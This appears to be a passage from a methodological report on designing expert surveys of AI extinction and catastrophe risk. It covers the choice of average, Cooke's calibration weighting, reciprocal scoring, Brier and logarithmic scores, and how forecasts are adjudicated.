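The choice of average can greatly change a survey's result. The same 1,321 answers from AI researchers give a median extinction risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority who answered 50% or more pull up the mean, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. Neither is the correct summary, so the organiser should choose one before seeing the data and publish the full distribution. The mean is more practical when respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because the averages also add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues use means for such questions and medians for most others.

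An organiser can also give more weight to respondents who have shown that they estimate well. The mathematician Roger Cooke published the best-known method in 1991. It works as follows:

1. The organiser prepares calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or soon will.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower.
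3. The organiser counts how often the truth falls below the low value, in each of the two ranges between the values, and above the high value. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. A statistical test turns the counts into a calibration score.
5. The organiser multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to experts below a cut-off.
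6. The weights then apply to the experts' answers to the real questions.

The test in the fourth step computes

2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of calibration questions, s is the share of true answers in each range and p is the expected share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get at least as large a result by luck. Suppose that the truth falls in the four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in 20 questions for one expert and 5 times in each range for another, whose ranges are too narrow. The first scores about 0.62 and the second about 0.0001, so the second will have practically no influence.

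Engineers, volcanologists and climate scientists have used the method, including to study the melting of ice sheets. In a 2017 analysis of 33 studies, Abigail Colson and Cooke used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted combination beat equal weights in most studies. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had found a much less convincing advantage in an earlier set of studies. Weights based on few questions partly reflect luck, and a single expert can end up with nearly all the influence.

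Suitable calibration questions are also hard to find for AI. Questions about next quarter's test scores or company revenues are easy to write and would identify people who follow AI closely, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that these people judge catastrophes better. Cooke's weights are therefore most useful for indicators similar to the calibration questions. For extinction, it is safer to publish both the weighted and unweighted results. The calibration questions may take each expert an hour or more, and respondents have to give the organiser a name or code so that their answers can be linked.

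### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody can settle in time. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks everyone the same question. Each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Since they expect the other group to be well informed and to try hard, their best strategy should be to work out the true answer.

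To test this, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 in which 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, share prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another (the reciprocal group) competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had its prizes drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third group. The small difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which took people's ranges into account, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but clearly better than the third.

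However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on questions that soon had answers. In a survey on extinction, neither group would have that incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) similarly describes the experiment as closer to scoring people against a trusted substitute for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. Karger's team also used the method to rank COVID-19 policies, but nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so this mainly shows that the method can be used in practice.

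Participants can also do well by agreeing on an answer that takes no research. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. If all of them write zero, they match and win. Karger and colleagues argue that one person known to work hard is enough to prevent this, if the others expect serious research to lead everyone to the same figure. That is a strong assumption for AI, where well-informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The method also discourages people from using evidence that the other group may not have. Large teams that share information reduce this problem, and keeping their membership secret makes it harder for friends to coordinate.

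In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have had better judgement in general, or just known what most participants thought. Rewarding people for matching the median would also have favoured conventional answers even if the minority was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which is the safest way to use them. An organiser could add a reciprocal question on extinction, which asks respondents to predict each other's answers, to a survey whose other questions will be settled by events, and record each respondent's own belief separately.

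### Publication and scoring

Before the survey opens, the organiser should publish the questions, the method of combining answers, and a naive benchmark for each question, such as its base rate. The organiser should then publish the anonymous individual answers with the results. Three years after the survey of AI researchers, Kauk could calculate the spread of their answers because Grace's team had made the data public.

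The Brier score works well for most indicators but barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare events. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. If it does happen, they score 0.96 and 0.998, although one forecaster considered the event 20 times as likely as the other did. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them better in that case, at 3.9 and 6.9. It also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so respondents need a warning before they answer.

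A scorer can add up probabilities as well. Saeri's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 without further safeguards, and the other six at least 5%. Together these imply

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

or at least two catastrophic risks on average, whether or not the risks are linked. A count of zero in 2030 would be evidence that the experts had exaggerated, but only modest evidence, because linked risks tend to occur together or not at all. Governments and companies may also have added safeguards, in which case the experts' lower estimates for that scenario apply. And someone would have to decide whether AI had caused a particular $100 billion loss.

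The organiser should therefore name an adjudicator in advance, along with a substitute and a rule for cancelling questions whose source disappears. The adjudicator will still be working on the table's question about loss of control in the summer of 2031, so the survey's budget has to cover at least four years after fieldwork.
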